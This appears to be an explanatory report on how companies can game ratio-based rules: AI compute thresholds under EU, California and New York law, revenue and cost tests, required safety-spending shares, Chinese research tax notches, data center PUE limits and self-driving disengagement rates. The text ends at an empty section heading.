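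Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. A third of Nemotron's total is 6 × 10²⁴, and a third of Llama's is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for further training therefore becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model if it started from Nemotron, but not if it started from Llama.

This is an attribute-based standard with a slope of one third, since every 3 FLOP used to train the original model allow 1 more FLOP of modification. The Commission considers the slope fairer than one fixed limit, which would be stricter for people who modify large models because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model.

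The formula for C shows what the ratio really measures. If the original model trained on D tokens and the modifier adds D′, the ratio is

6PD′ ÷ 6PD = D′ ÷ D

The number of parameters cancels out, as the Commission wanted, and the test becomes whether the new data exceed a third of the old. Of two small models in the guidelines, one has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so a modifier can add up to 1.1 trillion. The other has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier can add up to 12 trillion. The rule rewards starting from a model already trained on a lot of data, but this incentive is probably weak because modifiers would want such a model anyway.

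If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. If the original's compute exceeded the 10²⁵ or 10²³ figure for its class, the substitute is always stricter than a third of the actual compute, so the modifier gains no leeway from not knowing it.

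The bigger weakness appears when two companies share the work. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.15 × 10²⁵. A single company using that total would have crossed the systemic-risk line, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model as one life cycle. But the first company stayed below the line, and the second used 28% of the original compute. Under the indicative test, neither company has systemic-risk duties for the finished model unless the Commission steps in, and a third company could train it further.

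The Commission admits that few modifications reach a third today and calls the test mainly forward-looking. A fixed threshold would not rise with the original model's training compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### A line that moved with open models

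The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set the country allocations for chips, also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if they took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold was also relative, since the rule exempted any closed-weight model that used less training compute than the largest open-weight model. Restricting such a model's weights would do little when anyone could download a better model.

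That logic holds only if models trained with more compute are more capable. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would become free to export, however poor the open model was. A company with a closed model at 2 × 10²⁶ could in principle exempt it by publishing a wasteful model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. At $2 per H100-hour, the open model would cost more than $300 million in chip time, and the company's rivals would get the same exemption for free. Companies therefore had an incentive to do this, but it was probably too expensive.

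Nobody had a chance to try gaming the adjustable threshold. The largest open-weight model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with well under 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold had not yet moved. The government never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights.

### Ways to stay under the line

The cheapest way to stay under a compute limit is probably distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission leaves the larger model's training compute out of the smaller one's total. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, but the 2026 amendment deleted that clause. A lab can therefore train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled version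 trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The in-house model may still be covered in Europe, where the Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally in a way that is essential to a service it sells. It is unclear whether producing training data counts as essential.

Small versions of leading models are common. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, the small versions of its early reasoning models, with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But small models are cheaper to run, so OpenAI would have had a reason to build them even without a law.

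Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute after training. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers, and it tends to do better on hard problems the more it writes. None of the three laws counts this computation, though Europe and California do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Epoch AI declined to estimate training compute from the scores of o1 and similar models. Those scores partly reflect computation during use, so their usual link to training compute may not hold.

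Better data and better methods raise capability at the same FLOP. In Epoch AI's test, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which put it below the European threshold by compute and above it by performance. That gap could be noise, given the size of the typical error, but DeepSeek-V2 is harder to explain that way because its scores implied 4.6 times the compute it had used. This is ordinary technical progress, not gaming, but it weakens the threshold just as much. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* had already named efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to compute thresholds.

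Companies also routinely build on someone else's model, and the one-third rule allows this within limits. There is no sign that a company has divided a project this way to stay under a threshold. The Commission has remarked that few modifications come near a third, which suggests that companies mostly don't use what the rule allows.

The European rules handle splitting a run better than other responses to the limit. If a provider pauses a run at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and continues later, the compute from both parts counts toward the same total. If it trains two models separately and merges their weights, the compute for both counts. It could instead train one model for programming and another for biology, each below the threshold, and send each question to the right one. The guidelines don't add the compute for those two models together. But the models would duplicate much of their general training,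 and each would lack what the other had learned, so this looks expensive compared with the benefit of avoiding some paperwork and testing.

### Looking for models just under the line

If these responses are common, models should cluster below 10²⁵ FLOP, as Japanese cars did above their weight thresholds. No one appears to have published a test of this.

The closest available evidence on whether developers keep training runs just below the threshold is Epoch AI's list, which identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025 and another 22 that were probably below it but might not be. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. Their developers could have stayed below the threshold with slightly shorter runs but did not. This is weak evidence about current behavior, because all six models predate August 2, 2025, when the EU AI Act's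 duties for such models began to apply.

Outsiders would find it hard to count the models on each side of the line accurately. Japan's extra cars stood out in a single 10-kilogram bin, but many of the FLOP estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, which would spread any cluster across both sides of the line. The notifications the Commission receives would be more accurate, but only providers that cross the line have to send one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of ordinary general-purpose models must also document their computing resources and hand the documents over on request, although some open-source developers are exempt. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, could ask for those figures and do the count.

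The leading labs have little reason to try to stay under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3, and a lab at that scale would have to give up almost all its training compute to get below the threshold. The incentive is strongest for smaller developers near the threshold, who could also try to get it raised. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms.

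### A first filter

The best defense of a FLOP threshold is that it only has to give regulators an early and easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It shouldn't be expected to identify dangerous models by itself.

In outline, the EU rule lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, using benchmark results among other evidence. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and pointing to safeguards is not enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer that uses distillation to get down to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore can't be sure of escaping those duties, which makes the maneuver less worthwhile.

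This defense is good, but it works only if the Commission notices strong models whose providers never notified it and keeps the compute threshold up to date. LexisNexis called the Commission under-resourced in 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold would then cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, while better methods would allow more capable models to stay below it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so that legal test adjusts automatically, but the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption changes only when the Commission acts.

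California relies more heavily on the compute threshold, because *California SB 53* (2025) includes crossing 10²⁶ FLOP in its definition of a "frontier model". The legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that it may then need to pass another law.

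## Revenue, cost and spending shares as yardsticks

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that are both large and above the FLOP threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's amended law uses the same revenue threshold.

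### Revenue as a test of size

*More on SB 53*, in the newsletter Out of Control, points out that the $500 million revenue threshold covers everything a company sells, not just AI. A grocery chain with $600 million in sales that trained one frontier model would count as a large developer. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and $50 million in sales would not, even if its model were much stronger.

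AI labs often spend investors' money long before they earn much revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Its revenue that year was by most accounts far below $500 million, so a test with a $500 million revenue threshold would have left out one of the leading labs. The test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A lab that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would still count as a small developer until the end of 2027.

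The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A large technology company therefore can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI lab into a subsidiary with no sales. But if an investor owns 40% of a lab without controlling it, the investor's revenue doesn't count toward the lab's. Investors have other reasons to stop short of control, such as antitrust law, so regulators would struggle to tell whether a deal was meant to game the threshold.

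A lab could also change who makes the sale. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a lab's models through a cloud company, which keeps $150 million. If the lab is the seller, its gross revenue is probably $600 million. If the cloud company is the seller and pays the lab a fee, the lab may record only $450 million, even though the models, customers and risks are the same.

New York's law excludes some organizations regardless of their revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the law doesn't cover companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that it exempts accredited universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California has no such exemption for universities.

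An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million. Lawmakers raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly analysis, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department will instead send the legislature a recommendation each year, so changing the threshold requires another bill.

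### The price of a training run

Earlier bills used the cost of the model itself as a threshold. SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, originally used only a compute threshold. Critics objected that computing would get cheaper and the threshold would eventually cover far more than the most advanced models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that lawmakers responded by adding a second condition, a compute cost of at least $100 million. New York's original law counted a company as a large developer if it had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total, according to Cooley.

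A cost test needs a price for computing, but a company that owns its chips doesn't pay by the hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million hours on an H100 running at half its peak speed. The table shows four ways to price those hours, using hypothetical prices. The last two rows assume that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, runs nonstop, and needs 30 cents an hour for power and upkeep.

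| How the developer prices an H100-hour | Price per hour | Cost of the run | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting at the market rate | $2.00 | $112 million | Yes |
| Renting on a long contract | $1.70 | $95 million | No |
| Owning, with the cost spread over four years | $1.44 | $81 million | No |
| Owning, with the cost spread over six years | $1.06 | $60 million | No |

The accountant's choice between four and six years changes the cost by $21 million without changing the model. SB 1047 avoided this problem by having developers use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as they reasonably assessed it. That left them some room to choose between list prices and discounted ones. A market price is also hard to find for a chip that a company designs for itself and rents out only through its own cloud service, because the company sets the price as both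 seller and buyer.

A fixed sum buys more computation as prices fall. $100 million buys about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 an hour and 1.8 × 10²⁶ at $1. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both a cost threshold and a FLOP threshold, so the cost threshold would have become the binding one once the price fell below about $1.78 an hour.

The capability that a fixed sum buys has grown much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. These figures are for running a model, not training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall for a fixed score at 5-fold to 10-fold, and cites studies whose estimates range from 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending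 on the test and the level of performance.

Training costs for a given capability are also falling, but the estimates are less reliable. A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimates how much less computation later developers need to match an older model. One commenter considered a 16-fold to 26-fold yearly drop in the cost of reaching a benchmark score reasonable, if slightly high, but thought it overstated progress in training methods.

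If the training cost did fall 13-fold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $7.7 million next year and about $600,000 the year after. Even if the cost fell only 5-fold a year, the model would cost $4 million in two years. A cost test would then exempt developers of models that it once covered, even if none of them tried to avoid it.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. A $100 million threshold equals 23% of the company's compute spending in 2023, but only 0.25% of its current yearly rate. The threshold therefore no longer separates the largest labs from companies that spend a hundredth as much, and a growing number of capable models fall below it.

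The clause on distilled models in New York's original law covered only those that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. A distilled model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $9 million when compute is $2 an hour, but the clause would no longer cover it if the price fell to $1.10.

### Dividing chip speed by price

None of the US chip rules divides by price. Performance per dollar would be a poor limit because a seller could get under it by raising the price.

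An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a price of about $30,000, or 0.53 points of TPP per dollar. Under a hypothetical cap of 0.25, Nvidia could comply by charging about $63,000 for the same chip and returning the extra $33,000 or so to the buyer as free software, support or cloud credits. Inflating the price this way costs nothing, unlike padding a chip with extra silicon.

If officials could block the rebates, the cap would work as a minimum price. Chinese buyers would get fewer chips for their money, which serves the purpose of the controls, but Nvidia would keep the difference. An export tax would have the same effect on buyers, but the government would get the revenue. Neither would do much to stop a buyer with plenty of money, such as DeepSeek.

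The metric would also rank chips in the wrong order. The RTX 4090 gaming card launched at $1,599 with a TPP of about 5,300, or 3.3 points per dollar, six times the H100's figure. A cap strict enough to restrict the H100 would restrict gaming cards first. A shortage would raise prices and so loosen the limit when demand was highest, and a seller who undercut its rivals could need a license for a chip no faster than theirs.

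### Requiring a share of spending

Measures based on money can also set a minimum instead of a maximum. In 2023, a group of researchers including AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

If a law required this, S would be safety spending and T the total budget, and a company would need S ≥ T/3. Suppose a company spends $900 million on AI research, including $100 million on safety. It could move $200 million from other research to safety. It could relabel $200 million of existing work as safety, such as training models to follow instructions, which makes the models both safer and easier to sell. Or it could pay an outside partner to do $600 million of its other research as a service and, if the rule didn't count such payments, report $100 million of safety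 spending out of a $300 million total.

In 2023, OpenAI made a voluntary pledge of this kind, promising 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team that was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing sources familiar with the team, that it never received this computing power. According to Quartz's summary of that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people, though one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, also said publicly that OpenAI needed to devote much more computing to safety.

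The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the time, to be used over four years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*. A fixed denominator like this is hard to game, but it suits a growing company badly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year. If its computing power grew as fast, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still used only a tiny share of its computing power for safety.

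In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring means watching what models do, not researching how to make them safe. If the overhead applied to all of a company's computing, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units, or a sixth of the total. A company that could count this toward a one-third requirement would meet half of it before doing any safety research.

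### China's tax cut for research spending

The best evidence on how firms respond to a required share comes from Chinese tax policy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a program called InnoCom, which cuts a firm's income tax rate to 15% if its research spending passes a set share of its sales. Before 2008 the share was 5% for every firm, and the ordinary tax rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33%. Since 2008 the ordinary rate has been 25%, and the required share has depended on size:

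| Annual sales (yuan) | Required research share of sales |
|---|---|
| Below 50 million (about $7.75 million) | 6% |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% |
| Above 200 million (about $30 million) | 3% |

Each of these shares is a notch, a threshold that brings a large reward once a firm reaches it. A firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million saves 10 million yuan a year in tax by qualifying. If its research spending is 2.5% of sales, it needs to spend only 5 million yuan more to qualify.

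The study used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Each size group bunched only at its own threshold of 3%, 4% or 6%. Large foreign-owned firms did not bunch before 2008, when they already paid low taxes, but they bunched at 3% after the reform took away their tax advantage. As with the Japanese weight classes, this pattern is hard to explain without the rule. Among firms close enough to a threshold to respond, average reported research spending in 2011 was 10% higher for small firms, 17% for medium ones and about 25% for large ones.

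Part of the extra research spending was other costs relabeled as research. Chinese accounting rules list research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment, so a firm can report some of those costs as research. At the threshold, large firms' other administrative expenses fell by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The drop was 1.3% of sales for medium firms and 1.4% for small firms.

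Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of firms' choices to the data on large firms. They estimate that relabeling accounts for 24.2% of all the research spending, not just the increase, that firms reported when they moved up to the threshold. Real research spending also grew, by 16.4% for the median firm. These figures roughly imply that a firm that would have spent 100 yuan on research raises its real spending to 116 and reports about 154. About 37 of the extra 54 yuan, or around two thirds, is relabeled.

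Some of the drop in administrative expenses could reflect a real shift of resources or more careful bookkeeping. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their other estimates barely changed. Relabeling varied widely among firms, from 4.3% of reported research at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Overstating research cost firms little unless they overstated it by a lot, and firms with few good research projects relabeled the most.

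Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms manipulated their sales, either by understating them to raise their research share or by overstating them to reach a size group with an easier threshold. Tax officials could check sales against other firms' invoices, and managers wanted to report high sales because owners judged them by sales. This evidence favors the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. Revenue is a crude measure of an AI developer's risk, but auditors check it and investors want it to be high, so it is harder to game than a category of spending.

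A required spending share for AI safety would probably produce more relabeling than the Chinese program did. InnoCom firms had to pass a special audit, and accounting rules already covered research, whereas no accounting standard defines safety research. However, there are few large AI developers, so a regulator could examine each one closely. Chen and colleagues find that when relabeling is easy, a threshold can produce more real research per yuan of lost tax than a credit for every firm, because officials can concentrate their audits on the firms that apply.

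The size of the reward also affects relabeling. In simulations with a 6% threshold, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% increased real research but also raised the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points. A one-third requirement with heavy fines would give companies a similar incentive to stretch the definition of safety.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using a company's spending, with no test of its models, to decide whether the law covers it. Their sample text covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending avoids the lag in California's revenue test. Counting spending instead of sales covers a rich start-up with little revenue and leaves out a grocery chain with large sales but little AI research.

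Their main argument is that a model is the wrong unit to regulate. OpenAI's small model o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047. A system can also combine dozens of small models, none of them near a threshold. A law aimed at models also needs definitions like the European ones for modified models and failed training runs, whereas a law aimed at companies can require regular reports on whatever they are building.

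Some of the risk comes from a company's conduct rather than from any model. A company might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, or fail to screen an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to banking, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the institution. Drug regulators approve each product, but drugs change slowly, and once a pill has left the factory, its maker usually can't make it more dangerous.

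A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid proxies altogether. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a capability-based definition and update it as models change. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to test their own models for dangerous capabilities, because the results could bring them under the law.

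A company could try to stay below $1 billion by spreading its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, including the common-control tests in banking law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that it would be obvious. Their answer is convincing for splitting but less so for relabeling, such as booking research as product engineering or training chips as equipment for serving customers. The Chinese firms relabeled other costs as research to earn a tax cut, and an AI company near $1 billion would have a reason to do the reverse.

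Relabeling probably matters little for now, because the largest labs spend far more than the $1 billion threshold. At Anthropic's current rate of spending on compute, relabeling even 90% of it would leave $4 billion a year. But the threshold is a fixed sum, so it will need revising if spending keeps growing. Anthropic spent less than $500 million on compute in 2023, so the rule would probably not have covered the company then. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the threshold to need fewer changes than one based on compute.

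A body that supervises companies directly would still need such a line. Lawfare describes a proposed self-regulatory organization for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, subject to agency supervision and appeals to federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling.

The more serious objection to any test of company size is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a frontier model can help someone build a biological weapon, a model on an ordinary computer may be able to do so a year later, and its developer's revenue and research budget could be tiny. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this point and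 that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and argue that the largest developers would still need separate rules because new kinds of risk are likely to appear among them first.

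## Energy ratios for data centers and failure rates for driverless cars

Some ratios divide by an AI developer's size, measured by revenue or spending. Others divide by activity, such as the energy a data center's computers use or the miles a self-driving car covers. Firms can usually add activity easily, and they can choose the kind that costs them least.

### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data center uses in a year divided by the energy its computers use. The difference goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. At a PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would reach the computers.

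Suppose a data center draws 1.3 megawatts. Its computers use 1.0, another 0.1 is fixed, and the remaining 0.2 rises and falls with the heat the computers give off.

| Change | Computers (MW) | Everything else (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Move 0.05 MW of cooling fans from the building into the servers | 1.05 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Leave 0.2 MW of idle servers running | 1.20 | 0.34 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
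| Take 0.05 MW of fans out of the servers | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Do the same work on servers that need 0.8 MW | 0.80 | 0.26 | 1.06 | 1.33 |

Moving the fans saves no energy, but it lowers PUE because a fan inside a server counts as computing equipment. Running idle servers also lowers PUE, but it wastes electricity, and the extra 0.24 megawatts would cost about $170,000 a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. The last two changes save energy but raise PUE. Under a limit of 1.3, the site with the most efficient servers would be in violation even though it would use 18% less electricity than before.

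Liquid cooling is the practical way to take fans out of servers. It usually also cuts the building's cooling load, which lowers PUE, so switching to it doesn't always make the ratio worse.

Operators also have some choice about where to meter the computers' energy. The international standard for PUE accepts readings at the output of the backup power system, at the output of the distribution units, or at the equipment itself. If the wiring in between loses 0.03 megawatts, metering at the backup system counts that loss as computing and gives this site a PUE of 1.26.

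A utility meters a data center's total energy, but the denominator of PUE, the energy used by IT equipment, comes from the operator's own meters. No one appears to have published a check of reported PUE against independent measurements, as Reynaert and Sallee did for cars using fuel-card records, so the size of any gap is unknown.

### PUE limits in Germany and China

Germany wrote PUE limits into its Energy Efficiency Act in 2023, and the government now wants to loosen them. Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*, a law firm's summary, compares the act with the draft that the cabinet adopted on June 24, 2026. cloudmagazin (2026), a trade publication, gives the change in which sites the act covers:

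| | Act in force | Government draft |
|---|---|---|
| Older sites, from July 2027 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Older sites, from July 2030 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Sites that open from July 2026 | 1.2, within two years | 1.2, within four years |
| Smallest site covered | 300 kW of connected capacity | 500 kW of installed computing capacity |

The change in the last row loosens the law more than it seems to, because connected capacity includes cooling. A site with a PUE of 1.3 uses 300 kilowatts when its computers draw about 230, so the new threshold more than doubles the size at which such a site has to comply.

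The draft was not yet law in late October. The German parliament had scheduled its first reading for September 24 (Hausding, 2026, *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*). Industry and environmental groups disagreed about it in early October, ahead of a committee hearing (Oder, 2026, *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*). *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) accused the government of giving in to big technology companies when it should be limiting energy use. Even the strictest PUE limit doesn't cap energy use, since a site can double its electricity use at the same PUE.

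Operators have a reasonable complaint about the act's use of an annual average PUE. Gleiss Lutz points out that an operator often can't control how heavily its tenants use their machines. At half load, the hypothetical site's computers draw 0.5 megawatts and everything else draws 0.2, so its PUE rises from 1.3 to 1.4 with no change to the building.

The economics ministry's earlier drafts would have judged new sites by design PUE, the figure that engineers calculate when they plan the building. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an advocacy group, objected in April, and the cabinet dropped the idea. The cabinet was probably right, because the company that has to pass chooses many of the conditions behind a design figure, as it does in Europe's laboratory test for cars. The European Union has been considering both figures for sites that open from 2027, with a design PUE of 1.3 and a measured PUE of 1.4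 within three years, according to *China* (2025) by Uptime Institute, a firm that advises data center operators. Having both would at least show regulators how optimistic the designs are.

German law also requires new data centers to reuse a share of their energy as heat, 10% for those that open from July 2026 and 20% for those that open from July 2028. The draft would count heat that a data center uses in its own offices toward this share. Gleiss Lutz expects this to matter little, since offices need little heat. A separate exemption for sites with no viable heat network nearby probably matters more. The government intends it partly to give large AI data centers more choice of location.

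China's limits are stricter and took effect earlier. As of November 2025, the Uptime Institute listed them as a PUE below 1.3 for large new data centers, 1.25 or lower for new ones in the national computing hubs, and below 1.5 for existing sites by the end of 2025. Operators in key regions must meet the targets to get approval, and provinces can offer cheaper electricity to new projects that plan to meet them. In Uptime's survey, 84% of Chinese sites less than ten years old had a PUE below 1.5, and 35% were below 1.3, but few Chinese operators responded, and they reported their own figures.

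Chinese policy steers new data centers toward the country's west and north, partly because of the wind and solar power there. Around Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, the average temperature is about 6°C, so a site needs less cooling. That lowers PUE without better engineering, though it does save energy. But many sites there cool their servers by evaporating water, which is extremely scarce in the region. PUE counts only energy, so an operator can improve it by using more water. China had no national limit on data centers' water use when Uptime wrote, although Beijing and Shanghai had reportedly capped it at some sites.

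### Computing speed per watt

PUE also doesn't measure how much work the computers do with their electricity. China has asked data centers to reach advanced levels of work per unit of energy by 2030, but officials still have to decide how to measure it.

For chips, the nearest equivalent is computing speed per watt. In March 2025, Quartz, citing the Financial Times, reported that China's economic planning agency had asked companies to use energy-efficient chips in new and expanded data centers, and that Nvidia's H20 fell short. If China enforced the guidance strictly, Nvidia could lose about $17 billion in Chinese revenue, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing’s New Green Rules* (2025).

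The American density limit helps explain why the H20 did badly. The chip is an H100 with much of its arithmetic disabled, but its memory and connections still draw power. Its commonly listed maximum is 400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so it delivers about 6 points of TPP per watt, while the H100 delivers about 23. Cutting the chip's speed to meet Washington's cap on speed per square millimeter made it fail Beijing's new minimum for speed per watt.

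Accounts differ on whether Nvidia had already changed the chip or only offered to. TechPowerUp (2025) wrote that a modified H20 might be slower. That would make sense, because a chip's arithmetic circuits can run at a lower voltage when they run more slowly, and their power use then falls much faster than their speed. If 250 of the H20's 400 watts go to arithmetic and that part varies with the cube of the speed, running the chip 10% slower would cut its power to about 332 watts and raise its speed per watt by 8%. Matching the original total speed would take 11% more chips but 8% less electricity, which would be a real improvement in efficiency.

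If the guidance counts only peak arithmetic, power used by memory makes a chip look less efficient, even though fast memory made the H20 good at generating answers. Cutting the memory's power to improve the ratio would be gaming the metric. The guidance had little time to affect the design, because the US government required a license for the H20 a few weeks later.

Later events suggest that saving energy was not Beijing's main concern. Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* (2025) reports that by November 2025, China was subsidizing electricity for companies that used domestic AI chips, cutting their bills by up to half. According to the Financial Times, which the article cites, those chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than the H20. They would therefore use 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work, and halving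 the price would roughly offset the added cost.

Reports that the H20 missed an efficiency standard and later beat the domestic chips could both be right if the standard used peak arithmetic per watt and the later comparison used work done per watt, such as text generated. The choice of numerator would then have determined whose chips met the standard.

### Disengagements per thousand miles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report each disengagement, when the car left autonomous mode and a person took over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) describes annual reports that gave the date, location and cause of each disengagement and each car's monthly mileage. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise each drove more than a million miles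 and had about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles.

California never set a maximum failure rate. The pressure came from anyone who used the reports to rank companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the DMV did not intend the reports as a comparison.

The definition of a disengagement left room for judgment. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) quotes it as covering takeovers where the technology failed or where safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old system as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company following the narrow reading could omit a precautionary takeover that a rival following the broad one would report. The DMV also set no categories for causes, so researchers had to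 invent their own, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes.

Companies could also change the rate by changing where they drove. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on highways. A company that drives 10,000 miles on each reports 11 disengagements in 20,000 miles, or 0.55 per thousand. If it adds 80,000 highway miles, it reports 19 in 100,000, or 0.19 per thousand. The rate falls by almost two thirds with the same software. Outsiders couldn't correct for this because the reports didn't record what types of road the cars drove on, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Companies could also do their riskiest testing on private roads or in other states, where California didn't count it.

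A low takeover rate could even be dangerous, because the test driver decides when to take over and a company can lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the measure creates an incentive to improve the rate rather than safety. A company testing a new feature on hard streets with cautious drivers would report one of the worst rates in the state, even though it may be doing what the public would want.

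### What California counts now

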